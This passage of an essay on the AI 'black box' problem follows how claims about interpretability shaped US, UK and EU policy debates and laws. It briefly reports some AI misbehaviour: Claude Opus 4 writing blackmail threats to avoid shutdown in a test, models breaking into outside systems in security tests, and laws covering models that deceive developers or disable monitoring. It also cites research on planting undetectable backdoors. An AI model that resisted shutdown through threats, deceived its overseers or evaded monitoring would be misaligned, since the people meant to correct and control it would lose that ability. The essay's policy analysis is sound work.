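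*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports tests of several smaller open models on pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A simple classifier, given the models' internal activations, could pick the larger number more than 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked the models directly, the answers were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. The models seem to compute information about which number is larger and then often fail to use it. The researchers needed access to the activations to discover this, but the finding does not explain why the models fail to use the information.

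All this work supports the case for open weights. Several teams examined similar errors, some of them in the same model, and each can check what the others did. But the review came nearly two years after Transluce's demonstration, and the published explanations still disagree about why a model compares two decimals incorrectly.

A deliberately hidden error is also harder to find than an accidental one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows theoretically that a reviewer with full access to a model's weights may still miss a flaw planted on purpose.

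### What supporters of openness have claimed

In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances were "ensuring the integrity" of open models. Research on open weights can't guarantee a model's integrity.

*Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a letter sent to the US commerce secretary on 25 March 2024, was more careful. It came from 23 organisations, including Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and 24 academics. They wrote that open models advance safety by "accelerating our understanding of AI capabilities, risks, and harms" through independent research, which implies that this understanding is incomplete. They also said that openness makes it easier for regulators and journalists to audit AI systems, and cited research led by Stephen Casper on how seeing inside a model helps auditors, for example by allowing stronger attacks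 and more thorough interpretation.

The evidence supports all of this. The signatories listed "ensuring safety and security" among the goals that openness can support, but that is a weaker claim than saying openness achieves them. They also wrote, "We do not claim that openness is always beneficial". Like the firm, they opposed broad restrictions on releasing weights, but they did so without saying that anyone had solved the black-box problem.

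In its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA wrote that access to weights alone is not enough for more exhaustive testing, but is "necessary for most useful testing". The first claim agrees with the points above and with the agency's view that auditors need data and source code along with the weights. The second is debatable. Transluce could not have done its work without the weights, but evaluators learn a great deal about closed models by questioning them, including whether users can talk them out of their safeguards.

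NTIA was less careful when it wrote that scrutiny by more people allows developers to "ensure models' reliability and accuracy in scientific applications". The firm had also used "ensure", and the word is too strong in both cases, though NTIA applied it to a narrower area and surrounded it with qualifications. A few paragraphs later, the agency noted that outside evaluation may be hard to set up, partly because people cannot articulate how models can fail.

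The report affected policy. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions on open weights were justified, or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and not restrict the release of weights for the time being. Andreessen Horowitz had wanted that outcome, and Ramaswamy and Perault count the report among the signs that policy was turning in favour of open models. But NTIA's reasoning did not depend on models being explainable. It compared the risks that open weights add with the risks of closed models and existing technology, and found the difference uncertain. It also advised caution about restrictions because they could slow interpretability research.

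The research that NTIA had in mind often involves small models. The executive order limited NTIA's report to models with at least tens of billions of weights, which excludes Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion. Results from a model of that size are useful evidence of what researchers can do, but they don't show that the same methods would work as well on the larger models that worried the government.

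The industry's letter of 24 July 2026 appeared during a larger dispute. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* traces the alarm to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests, and to a Chinese developer's release of the weights of Kimi K3, a model close to the best in the world. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia and Microsoft led the group behind the letter. Andreessen Horowitz was among those who signed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235, and Microsoft later counted more than 270.

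Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) revives the comparison with software. Its signatories wrote that open models let a broad community "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time". Nearly all of that is well supported. People can examine a model's behaviour without being able to explain it, and Transluce's work is an example of outsiders identifying a fault. The signatories hedged the comparison, writing that safety "may depend on" letting more people test models. They also admitted that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

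That admission weakens another of their claims, that many teams can find and fix vulnerabilities in open models. A team can publish a safer version, but copies of the old one stay in use. Open-source software has the same problem, but a programmer can read which lines an update changed. A model update may change billions of numbers, and users have to test it to find out whether the fault is gone and whether a new one has appeared.

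Anthropic did not sign the letter. According to Willison's summary of his reply, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, but warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. His objection was about who would have the models, so it would stand even if researchers could explain every weight. Axios reported that the Trump administration was by then close to issuing a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models. It is unclear whether the letter influenced that process.

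The 2026 letter is far better worded than the 2023 sentence, since its signatories claimed only that outsiders can find faults, not that they can rule them out. Its main defect on transparency is that it is one-sided. The signatories warned that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" but did not mention that open models can too.

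## What British and American legislators did with conflicting evidence

By early 2024, the US Senate and the House of Lords had both received Andreessen Horowitz's assurance that the black-box problem was solved. They had also heard the opposite from other people. Legislators seldom explain which submissions persuaded them, so anyone who wants to know whether the assurance made a difference has to look for signs of it in what they later published. Four signs would count as influence:

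1. A report cites the claim. This shows that somebody read it, although a committee may cite a claim only to reject it.
2. A member repeats the claim in a speech or a question.
3. A recommendation depends on the claim, so that it would no longer follow if the claim were false.
4. A draft changes after the claim arrives, in the direction that the claim supports.

A recommendation that depends on the claim would be the strongest sign, because legislators can have their own reasons for reaching a conclusion that a firm likes. Even if all four signs are missing, the claim may have had an unrecorded effect. A senator could have read Andreessen's statement, felt reassured, and dropped an idea for a rule before mentioning it to anyone.

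### What the senators received

*Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (May 2024), the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's policy roadmap, describes the AI Insight Forums that Schumer and three other senators ran. The senators heard from more than 150 experts over nine forums and hoped the experts would challenge one another.

Andreessen was one of 21 participants in the forum on 24 October 2023. Another was Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who researches mechanistic interpretability and heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), he told the senators that his students and colleagues had made "incredible strides", but that "there is still much work to be done" before anyone could reliably understand and predict the behaviour of the most advanced systems. Reliable prediction is close to level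 4, which Andreessen Horowitz's argument for open models also required. The senators therefore received two incompatible answers to the same question.

Tegmark was not a neutral witness. His institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and he asked the senators to require independent audits and licences before companies could deploy highly capable systems. But he acknowledged progress in interpretability research, and his account agrees with what Anthropic had published that month.

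The senators had already held a separate forum on transparency and explainability when Casado repeated the firm's sentence on 6 December. They now received two more statements that contradicted him. One came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has worked on AI for more than 40 years. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he accepted that people can examine a model's internals, but wrote that models are black boxes "because their internals are largely impossible to understand". Casado's comparison with open-source software is weak on this point, because reviewers of that software can understand what they read.

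The other statement came from Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) said of AI systems that "we currently have no real understanding of how they work". He quoted a television interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people had designed the learning algorithm but did not really understand how the resulting networks do things. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, had taken the opposite side by signing the firm's letter to Biden a month before Bourgon's statement.

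The firm's critics should meet the same standard as the firm, and Bourgon's wording goes slightly too far. He wrote that researchers who look inside the box see only trillions of fractional numbers. Two months earlier, Anthropic had shown that researchers could find features for Arabic script and DNA sequences in a very small model. Russell's statement is consistent with results like that because he qualified it with "largely". Bourgon could have corrected his sentence without weakening his argument, but Casado would have lost his only answer to the main technical objection if he had corrected his own.

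Neither the three critics nor the firm cited a paper on interpretability, so a Senate aide comparing their statements would have seen unsupported assertions on both sides. The aide could still have asked the firm which advance it had in mind, because a firm that says a problem is solved can identify the solution, while critics who disagree can only point out that there isn't one.

Russell's main proposal offered another way to test the claim. He wanted developers to prove to regulators, before release, that a system would not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers or defaming real people. Such a proof is level 4 understanding applied to a short list of failures. Nobody could have supplied one for a large language model in 2023, and Russell expected the rule to push developers into research on making their systems predictable. If Casado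 had been right that the problem was solved, the developers he invested in should have been able to meet much of this requirement, and a senator could have asked him whether they would accept it.

Schumer opened the December forum with a list of pressing issues that included the pros and cons of releasing model weights and "our lack of understanding" of how advanced AI systems will interact with each other. The first item shows that the majority leader still regarded the case for open weights as unsettled six weeks after Andreessen's statement. The second was not a reply to Andreessen, because it concerns how multiple systems interact rather than how a single model works.

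### Explainability in the Senate roadmap

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap contains suggestions for the Senate committees that write bills. Its main passage on opacity, under the heading of high-impact uses, is about whether companies that use AI obey existing law. The group wrote that some AI systems "have been referred to as 'black boxes'", which may raise doubts about whether companies with such systems comply. It added that if a company can obey a law only by knowing how its system works, "the opaque nature of some AI systems may be unacceptable". Lending is an example, because a US lender has to tell applicants why it refused them.

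The senators then encouraged committees to look for gaps in the law and make sure regulators can get the information they need. If necessary, committees could impose requirements, including explainability, on high-risk uses case by case. In a separate item, the senators asked committees to explore "if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary". This language is cautious and non-binding, but committees would hardly need to consider whether opacity was acceptable if the industry had already eliminated it.

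The senators also wanted to fund more research on explainability, which they listed among the "foundational trustworthy AI topics" for a research programme across the federal government. The programme was part of a push to raise spending on non-defence AI to at least $32 billion a year. The part of the roadmap with "Explainability" in its title covers topics such as telling people when a product uses AI, the data that developers train on, and copies of a person's voice or likeness, but it contains no proposal about explaining a model's decisions.

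Outsiders can detect none of the four signs in the roadmap. The senators did not cite, repeat or rely on the firm's claim in their recommendations. An appendix lists Andreessen and Tegmark next to each other and refers readers to the participants' written statements, but it only records who attended and does not endorse their views. The senators asked committees to investigate the implications of different ways of releasing a model, from closed to fully open source. Without an earlier draft, nobody outside the working group can tell whether the text on opacity was softened after Andreessen's or Casado's statement arrived.

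The senators wrote that people have referred to some AI systems as black boxes, without saying themselves that the systems are. They may have chosen this wording because witnesses had disagreed. But it is also ordinary committee caution, and it would be natural in a document about every kind of AI, including kinds that are easy to explain.

The senators seem to have accepted much of what the firm's critics said about the problem, but their roadmap leaves out most of the remedies those critics wanted. Tegmark and Bourgon wanted licensing, and Russell wanted proof of safety before release. The senators instead encouraged companies to test their systems and hold back any that could not meet industry standards, and they asked committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release. This suited Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed strict rules. But the firm had also argued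 that regulation would burden start-ups and help China, and many other people said the same. Nobody can separate the effect of one false sentence from the effect of those arguments, particularly as the forums were private.

### The House of Lords committee

The British record is fuller than the American one. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and reviewed over 900 pages of written submissions. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor of computer science, was its specialist adviser. The committee published its evidence online and cited sources in footnotes. Readers can therefore compare the evidence with the report, which makes an omission from the report more informative than one from the Senate roadmap.

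The committee sided with the firm's opponents on opacity without mentioning the dispute. Citing Sense about Science, a charity that promotes the use of evidence in public life, it explained that people typically describe how a language model reaches an answer as a black box "because it is not always possible to trace exactly how" the model uses an input, though efforts were under way to improve insight. It later called large language models "very complex and poorly understood". It also thought some improvement in interpretability within three years was highly likely, which implies that it did not consider the problem fully solved.

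The committee also considered whether the government should acquire its own language model for public services. It concluded that one could be valuable if several problems, including interpretability, could be resolved, but that it was too early to consider language models for critical national infrastructure or the legal system. If a model connected to the water or electricity supply suddenly failed, the committee wrote, its black-box nature might make the fault extremely difficult to fix.

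John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at the University of York, told the Lords committee that aviation engineers design software so that they can find a fault quickly and fix it with confidence. The committee noted that it took 45 minutes to find the bug behind the 2014 failure of Britain's air traffic control system. McDermid did not believe that anyone could yet analyse a language model in this way. Russell, who testified to both the Lords and the Senate, added that the nuclear industry had to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure was, and that developers of language models could not do this.

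The committee cited the firm's submission in eight footnotes in the first six chapters of the report, which cover the technology, the market, government strategy, risk and the approaches of other countries. None of those footnotes concerns opacity.

| Point for which the committee cited the firm | Other sources it cited for the same point |
|---|---|
| Britain must consider what it means to cede commercial advantage to states with different values | None |
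| Policy should support responsible innovation | Google, Meta, Microsoft and two others |
| A market dominated by closed models carries risks, such as concentrated power | An article on monopoly power |
| Concern about regulatory capture is mounting | Neil Lawrence of Cambridge University, two organisations and a news report |
| The largest AI businesses must not become a "government-protected cartel" | None (the committee quoted the firm) |
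| People worry about corporate influence over AI policy | Two articles and two organisations |
| Computing costs are putting research on language models beyond universities | A report by the consultancy McKinsey |
| Talk of existential risk distracts from more immediate risks | A lawyer at Clifford Chance |

This is some evidence that the firm's arguments about competition and priorities influenced the committee, although the committee usually had other sources for the same points. In these chapters, it took nothing from the firm's sentence about the black box. Members or their staff may have recognised the sentence as false or found it irrelevant. The report does not show which, because the committee neither repeated the claim nor corrected it.

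The committee's position on open models partly suited the firm. It advised the government not to stifle low-risk providers of open models and called a complete ban "disproportionate and likely ineffective". Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, told the committee that the government would be very much in favour of open models if their abilities could stay as they were, but that he worried about what malicious people might do with the next generation. The committee shared this worry and asked the new AI Safety Institute, a government body, to find ways of tracking models after release and to review how far it is safe to publish some models' code, weights and training data.

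The committee's reasoning did not depend on anyone being able to explain a model. It wanted open models because they are cheaper and make the market more competitive, and it feared them because nobody can recall them after release. It also heard that openness improves transparency and lets a wide community make improvements, including to security. This is the more modest form of the argument from open-source software, and it holds without a solution to the black-box problem. The committee did not recommend protecting open models on the ground that researchers could now verify their integrity, which would have depended on the firm's claim.

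The committee's discussion of regulatory capture applies to Andreessen Horowitz as well as to the firm's rivals. The committee warned that companies could capture regulators by lobbying, and that officials with too little technical knowledge might depend on a handful of industry experts. Andreessen Horowitz had warned of regulatory capture by the largest AI companies. But the firm, which invests in AI start-ups, was also using technical authority to shape the rules when it told Parliament, wrongly and without a reference, that a scientific problem was solved.

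The committee recommended safeguards including more technical training for officials, outside criticism of policy proposals, and "red teaming", in which people argue against a plan to expose its weaknesses. A red team could have exposed the weakness in the firm's submission simply by asking for a source.

### The Lords debate of November 2024

The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, more than five months after Casado admitted that the claim was false. According to the official record, Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, opened with competition, proportionate regulation and copyright. She urged ministers to avoid policies that limit open-source AI development or shut out smaller companies. She also wanted any new safety tests to apply only to the largest and riskiest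 models, and warned again about regulatory capture by established technology companies.

A partner at Andreessen Horowitz could have agreed with most of that, but Stowell did not say or imply that anyone could now explain how models reason. She still supported mandatory tests for the riskiest models, as her committee had in its report, which called reliance on voluntary commitments naive. Her speech illustrates why agreement with a firm's policy is weak evidence that its technical claims had any effect.

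Baroness Featherstone, another member of the committee, mentioned opacity in passing while speaking about copyright. She recalled discussions of whether a work could still belong to the original artist when something new was being created "in a black box—or maybe it was a sandbox, I cannot remember". (A sandbox is an isolated environment for testing software.) The remark was light, and she did not need the exact term to argue that artists deserve payment, but she was unsure of it even after sitting through the inquiry, which many of her colleagues had not done.

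Lord Knight, who joined the committee after it had finished the report, spoke of a "big problem of conscious incompetence in the House", where most members leave technology to a small group of regulars. He included himself and the other regulars, saying they had only the confidence to be curious about what they did not know. If he was right, few peers knew enough to recognise the firm's sentence as false, so they relied on the committee having asked many other witnesses.

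### The House of Commons committee

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was more direct, describing the black box in its May 2024 report on the governance of AI as perhaps the most far-reaching challenge that AI presents. The firm had not addressed any of its four documents to this committee, so the report is better evidence of what British legislators could conclude without the firm's input than of the firm's influence.

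The committee recommended stronger testing of what models produce instead of demanding that developers explain their models. It reasoned that if nobody can follow the steps that lead to an answer, people have to judge the model by its answers. For example, if an employer uses a model to score job applications, a tester can submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. If applications with names common in one ethnic group consistently score lower, the tester has found a bias without knowing anything about the model's weights.

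This recommendation depends on the black-box problem being unsolved, so it is the reverse of the third sign. The Lords committee's call for mandatory safety tests is similar, though it also rested on doubts that companies would keep their promises.

Testing outputs is a sensible but limited response to opacity. The employer's tester would miss a bias that appears only when an application mentions a career break, unless someone thought to vary that too. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the Lords committee that no tests for AI yet came close to even the first stage of a drug trial. The Commons committee was therefore asking regulators to rely on tests that scientists still had to develop for the most capable models.

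## Opacity as an argument for and against AI laws, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, the California legislature passed a bill that would have turned part of the safety advocates' case into law. SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a size that no publicly released model had reached. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a catastrophe, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

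Newsom's veto message, reproduced in full in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), does not discuss whether anyone can explain a model. His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, but wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". A reader could take that as a comment on how little anyone knows about these models, though Newsom did not make the connection.

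### What Andreessen Horowitz argued this time

Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047 from early summer. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024), a question-and-answer piece on the firm's site, Anjney Midha, then a general partner, argued that the bill would require developers to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. Midha called this an "impossible standard" because nobody can prove a negative.

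On 1 July, Wiener sent the firm and the start-up incubator Y Combinator an open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), accusing them of spreading falsehoods. The letter is about what the bill would do to developers and does not mention opacity either. Wiener wrote that the bill required no licence and did not apply to start-ups, and that the large laboratories had already promised to do the safety testing it would make compulsory.

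Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August in a 14-page letter from its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. He made seven objections:

- The thresholds were arbitrary and would soon catch start-ups.
- Criminal penalties for false statements would deter innovation.
- The bill created new civil liability.
- It would hurt California's economy.
- Its terms were vague.
- The shutdown requirement was too heavy a burden.
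- The bill favoured closed models over open ones.

He added that the bill was unconstitutional because it interfered with trade between states, and unnecessary because the law already banned the worst harms.

Ramaswamy did not claim anywhere in the letter that the black-box problem was solved. He came nearest in the objection about open models, where he wrote that governments and the public can evaluate them "in a more transparent manner". This is true of open models compared with closed ones. Elsewhere he almost argued the reverse of the firm's 2023 position. He complained that there were no standard benchmarks for assessing AI safety, and that company officers would have to swear to inherently imprecise statements about risk. If recent advances had really made models explainable, both difficulties should have been much smaller.

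The firm may have dropped the 2023 sentence because Casado had conceded by 7 June that it was false. But its absence from the letter is weak evidence of a change of mind, because Ramaswamy was answering Wiener point by point and Wiener had not raised the subject.

The dispute in 2024 was about whether the firm had misdescribed the bill. *Lies and deception*, the article that Lovely co-wrote, singles out Midha's statement about proof. The bill asked developers for "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and its text said that this did not mean full or practical certainty. *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) makes the same point about a claim by the firm's partners that developers would have to certify that their models "cannot be used to cause harm". The critics are right that Midha's statement was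 overstated, since the text available to him contradicted it. Ramaswamy quoted the definition of reasonable assurance in August and complained only that it gave too little guidance. That is a fair criticism of a vague standard, but it does not make the standard impossible to meet.

The firm had a better case on criminal liability. Developers would have had to submit a statement about a model's risks under penalty of perjury. Wiener thought the firm's warning of criminal liability was misleading because it didn't mention that only people who lied on purpose would face it. Ramaswamy replied that he was reporting the plain text and that an officer who left out some unlikely disaster might risk prosecution, but he accepted that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct. The firm's warning was true but incomplete, and an honest mistake about what a model could do would have been very unlikely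 to send anyone to prison.

The two sides also disagreed about open models. The firm said that a developer could not shut down a model after releasing its weights. Wiener answered that the shutdown duty was never meant to cover models outside the developer's control, and that he had amended the bill to make this clear. Ramaswamy maintained that the amendment protected only modified versions, not the original model. This dispute was about the bill's drafting, and being able to explain every weight would not have changed it.

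### Four arguments that start from opacity

People have used the state of interpretability research to argue for quite different policies. For each argument, the table lists the claim about models separately from the further assumption the argument depends on.

| Claim about models | Further assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can explain them well enough to rule out dangerous failures | Officials can learn enough from tests to decide which models are safe to release | Governments should require tests and licences |
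| Nobody can explain them well enough to rule out dangerous failures | A rule that no developer can satisfy amounts to a ban | Governments should not demand proof of safety |
| Researchers can now explain them | People who can explain a system will find and fix its flaws | Rules are unnecessary |
| Companies cannot explain the weights but do know which data, instructions and filters they chose | Companies use their ignorance of the weights to avoid questions about those choices | Companies should disclose the choices and answer for them |

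Opacity is a strong reason to test AI models, as the House of Commons committee recognised, but licensing them is harder to justify on the same ground. Opacity alone does not rule out licensing, since regulators approve medicines such as lithium, which doctors have prescribed for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled account of how it works. But a drug trial measures how often harm occurs in patients who resemble future patients, whereas a language model's users keep typing things that no tester has tried, and one new jailbreak can invalidate a good test result. An official might therefore license a dangerous model in good faith. Supporters of licensing can answer that refusing a model that fails a test is worthwhile even if passing proves little. That justifies a power to block models, but not treating a licence as a certificate of safety. SB 1047 would have required assessments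 without licences.

The argument that nobody can prove an AI system safe succeeds against a rule that demands proof, such as the one Stuart Russell proposed to the US Senate in 2023. Russell wanted developers to hold back their systems until they could comply, so he and his opponents disagree less about the science than about who should bear the consequences of not knowing whether a system is safe. The argument fails against SB 1047 because people routinely give reasonable assurances about things they can't prove, as a structural engineer does when signing off a bridge without proof that it will survive every storm.

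In his version, Midha blamed vague definitions rather than opacity, and he described AI models as neutral tools, no different from databases. Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, came closer to an argument from ignorance. According to Lovely's article on the industry's opposition, Lofgren wrote that the bill was premature because the science of AI safety "is still in its infancy". Lovely replies that the companies apply this caution to regulation but not to building more powerful models. The reply has force, because if a developer cannot give even reasonable assurance that its product won't help someone kill large numbers of people, the immaturity of the science is a reason to delay the product as well as the law.

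Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 argument against AI regulation would fail even if the firm were right that models are now transparent. Engineers can explain the software that flies an aircraft, and governments still regulate aviation strictly. Being able to explain a fault doesn't oblige a company to look for it or pay for the repair. A customer could also still use a fully understood model to design a weapon.

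After the veto, Casado (2024) made a different case in *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*, arguing that governments should make new rules only for "marginal risk", meaning risk that AI adds to what existing computer systems already pose. He pointed out that earlier alarms, such as the fear that OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, had come to little. This argument is better than the 2023 one because people can check it, and it doesn't require models to be explainable. However, opacity limits how much the record of past models can show about future ones. Without knowing why past models behaved well, nobody can be confident that a more capable one will do the same.

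In *The Black Box Myth*, published in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, the critic and artist Eryk Salvaggio (2025) argues that companies hide behind the black box. He accepts that researchers cannot trace how a network's connections produce its output. But he objects to stretching the term to cover things companies know perfectly well, such as the training data, the criteria for judging it, the filters that change text on its way in or out, and the system prompt (hidden instructions that a company places before the user's text). He calls these "design decisions" and wants companies to publish them. His best example is Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which he describes as a standard model set apart by a line in its system prompt telling it to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Someone puzzled by one of Grok's answers would learn more from that line than from a list of features.

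Salvaggio is right that companies could disclose such choices today, without waiting for advances in interpretability research. He is asking for level 2, which the companies already have.

Salvaggio is less convincing when he plays down what remains unexplained. In one test he discusses, Anthropic told its model Claude Opus 4 that an engineer planned to shut it down and hinted that the engineer was having an affair. The model wrote a blackmail threat in 84 per cent of runs, which Salvaggio attributes to statistical patterns that the prompt had shaped. The set-up explains why blackmail came up, but not why the figure was 84 per cent rather than 20, or whether the model would do the same in a less contrived situation. He also writes that whatever is most common in the training data is most common in the output. This is too simple, because it would not explain why Llama 3.1 8B compared 9.8 and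 9.11 correctly in one layout and wrongly in another.

The claim that companies cite opacity to escape responsibility needs evidence of what they gained, and Salvaggio gives no case in which a company avoided a legal duty this way. His main example, Dario Amodei, has used opacity to argue for faster interpretability research and for making companies disclose how they use interpretability in testing. Opacity can still be good for business, as Salvaggio says, because a mysterious product sounds more impressive than one its makers can't fully control.

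### Paying for interpretability research

Some researchers made the more modest argument that governments should pay to reduce opacity. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (March 2025), Bau, McGrath and colleagues asked the US government for sustained funding, computing power set aside for interpretability, and a working group on standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

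The paper also proposed a middle way between open and closed models, based on the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project directed by David Bau. The developer keeps the model's weights on secure computers, and researchers send programs there to record and change the model's activations while it runs. They receive the results but cannot copy the weights. This would allow experiments like Transluce's on closed models without an irreversible release, but the developer would have to agree. The paper reported that researchers studying models that reason at length were concentrating on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave them no such access to its own.

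Bau and his co-authors say that current AI systems are black boxes, but their optimism about the future goes further than their evidence. They write that with the right tools "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach", and support this with successes such as teaching chess grandmasters new concepts from the game-playing system AlphaZero. Extracting some useful concepts from a model is level 3 work, and it doesn't show that researchers will eventually be able to explain everything. They also work at organisations that would benefit from the funding, just as Andreessen Horowitz stood to benefit from lighter rules. But their claim is a forecast, and a reader who doubts it can still accept that the research deserves money.

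In *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the White House (2025) also described the inner workings of the most advanced systems as "poorly understood". It said that experts know in general how language models work but often cannot explain why one produced a particular output, which makes behaviour hard to predict. The plan recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by the defence research agency DARPA, and making these topics a priority in the next national research plan. These recommendations overlap with those of Bau and his colleagues, who had offered their paper for use in drafting the plan, but the White House did not adopt the NIST working group they proposed. There is no public record of what the plan's drafters relied on.

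The Trump administration, like Andreessen Horowitz, wanted fewer rules for AI and more open models, but it stated in its plan that the black-box problem was unsolved. It wanted to fund research because the armed forces cannot safely rely on systems they can't predict. Andreessen Horowitz had treated opacity as an objection it had to remove before it could argue for light regulation, but the plan shows that a government can acknowledge opacity and still regulate lightly.

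In the plan, the White House wanted federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who "ensure" that their systems are objective and free from ideological bias imposed from above. A developer can publish its instructions to the model and test its answers on many political questions, but it cannot confirm that the model is free of bias by inspecting the weights, because of the opacity that the White House itself acknowledged a few pages later.

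An AI policy fellow suggested a different purchasing rule in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation. Agencies would prefer more interpretable systems for high-stakes work and count a poor understanding of a model as part of its cost. This would give companies a commercial reason to do interpretability research. But agencies would need a way to rank models by interpretability, and the fellow admits that producing one may be premature. Until researchers agree on a measure, a company could win the preference by showing attractive diagrams of a few features.

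### What the new laws require

On the day he vetoed the bill in 2024, Newsom announced that he was bringing in experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the resulting report, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes, and Newsom signed it in 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, since August 2025.

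| Law | Tests | Documents | Incident reports | Explanation of internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk, and follow what they publish | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Yes, normally within 15 days | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as California | Safety framework | Yes, within 72 hours | No |
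| AI Act (EU), general-purpose models | Compulsory for the most powerful models, including attempts to make them misbehave | Technical documentation and a summary of the training data | Yes, for the most powerful models | Not in practice |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing risk, but leaves much of its content to them. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the framework must describe, among other things, the standards the developer follows, the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, and how it reduces the risk. The developer must comply with its framework and, when it releases a model, summarise the results of its risk assessments and describe any part that outsiders played in them. A company could meet these requirements with behavioural tests alone, because the law allows interpretability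 work in the assessments but does not require it.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the final law is much closer to California's. Even the stricter June version dealt with opacity by requiring better evidence about how models behave, and neither version required developers to explain how a model reaches an answer.

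The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to explain a model's internals. An annex lists what a developer must document for regulators, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, training process, and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". Read literally, the last item would require a developer to say what billions of weights are for, which nobody can do. Legislators probably did not intend this, since nearly the same phrase appears in the Act's rules for high-risk systems, some of which are simple enough for a developer to say what each parameter contributes. The words "as applicable" allow the developer of a large language model to omit this explanation.

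The Act also allows the European Commission to examine a model directly and request access to it, including its source code. This is more than either American law provides, but the Commission's staff would have as much trouble explaining the model as the developer's staff would.

The EU's legislators came close to assuming that publishing a model's weights makes it transparent. They wrote in the Act's preamble that open models ensure "high levels of transparency and openness" if developers publish the weights along with information about architecture and use. Less powerful open models are therefore exempt from some of the documentation duties. But the legislators also recognised that publishing weights does not necessarily reveal much about the training data, so even the developers of these models must provide a summary of it. This requirement and a separate Californian law on training data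 each address part of Salvaggio's complaint, but none of these laws requires a company to publish its system prompt.

The lack of explanations could matter most in practice for incident reporting. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists loss of control of a model among the events that SB 53 covers. Another is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer, outside a test designed to provoke them, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer can report only the deception it detects. It needs no interpretability research to discover that a model disabled a monitoring program if the logs record it. But when a model gives a false but plausible account of why it took some action, the text alone may not reveal the deception. Examining the activations might, but SB 53 does not require anyone to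 do so.

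## How laboratory findings became reports of an opened black box

Anthropic's interpretability researchers study activations partly because they hope to catch deception that a model's text conceals, and several reports of their work have said that the black box is open. The company usually publishes a major finding both as a long technical paper and as a short post for general readers, and journalists quote freely from the post. The post can omit qualifications made in the paper, and a headline can omit those that remain.

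### Features in a commercial model, 2024

When *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared in 2023, nobody knew whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried them on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were using at the time. The work had four steps:

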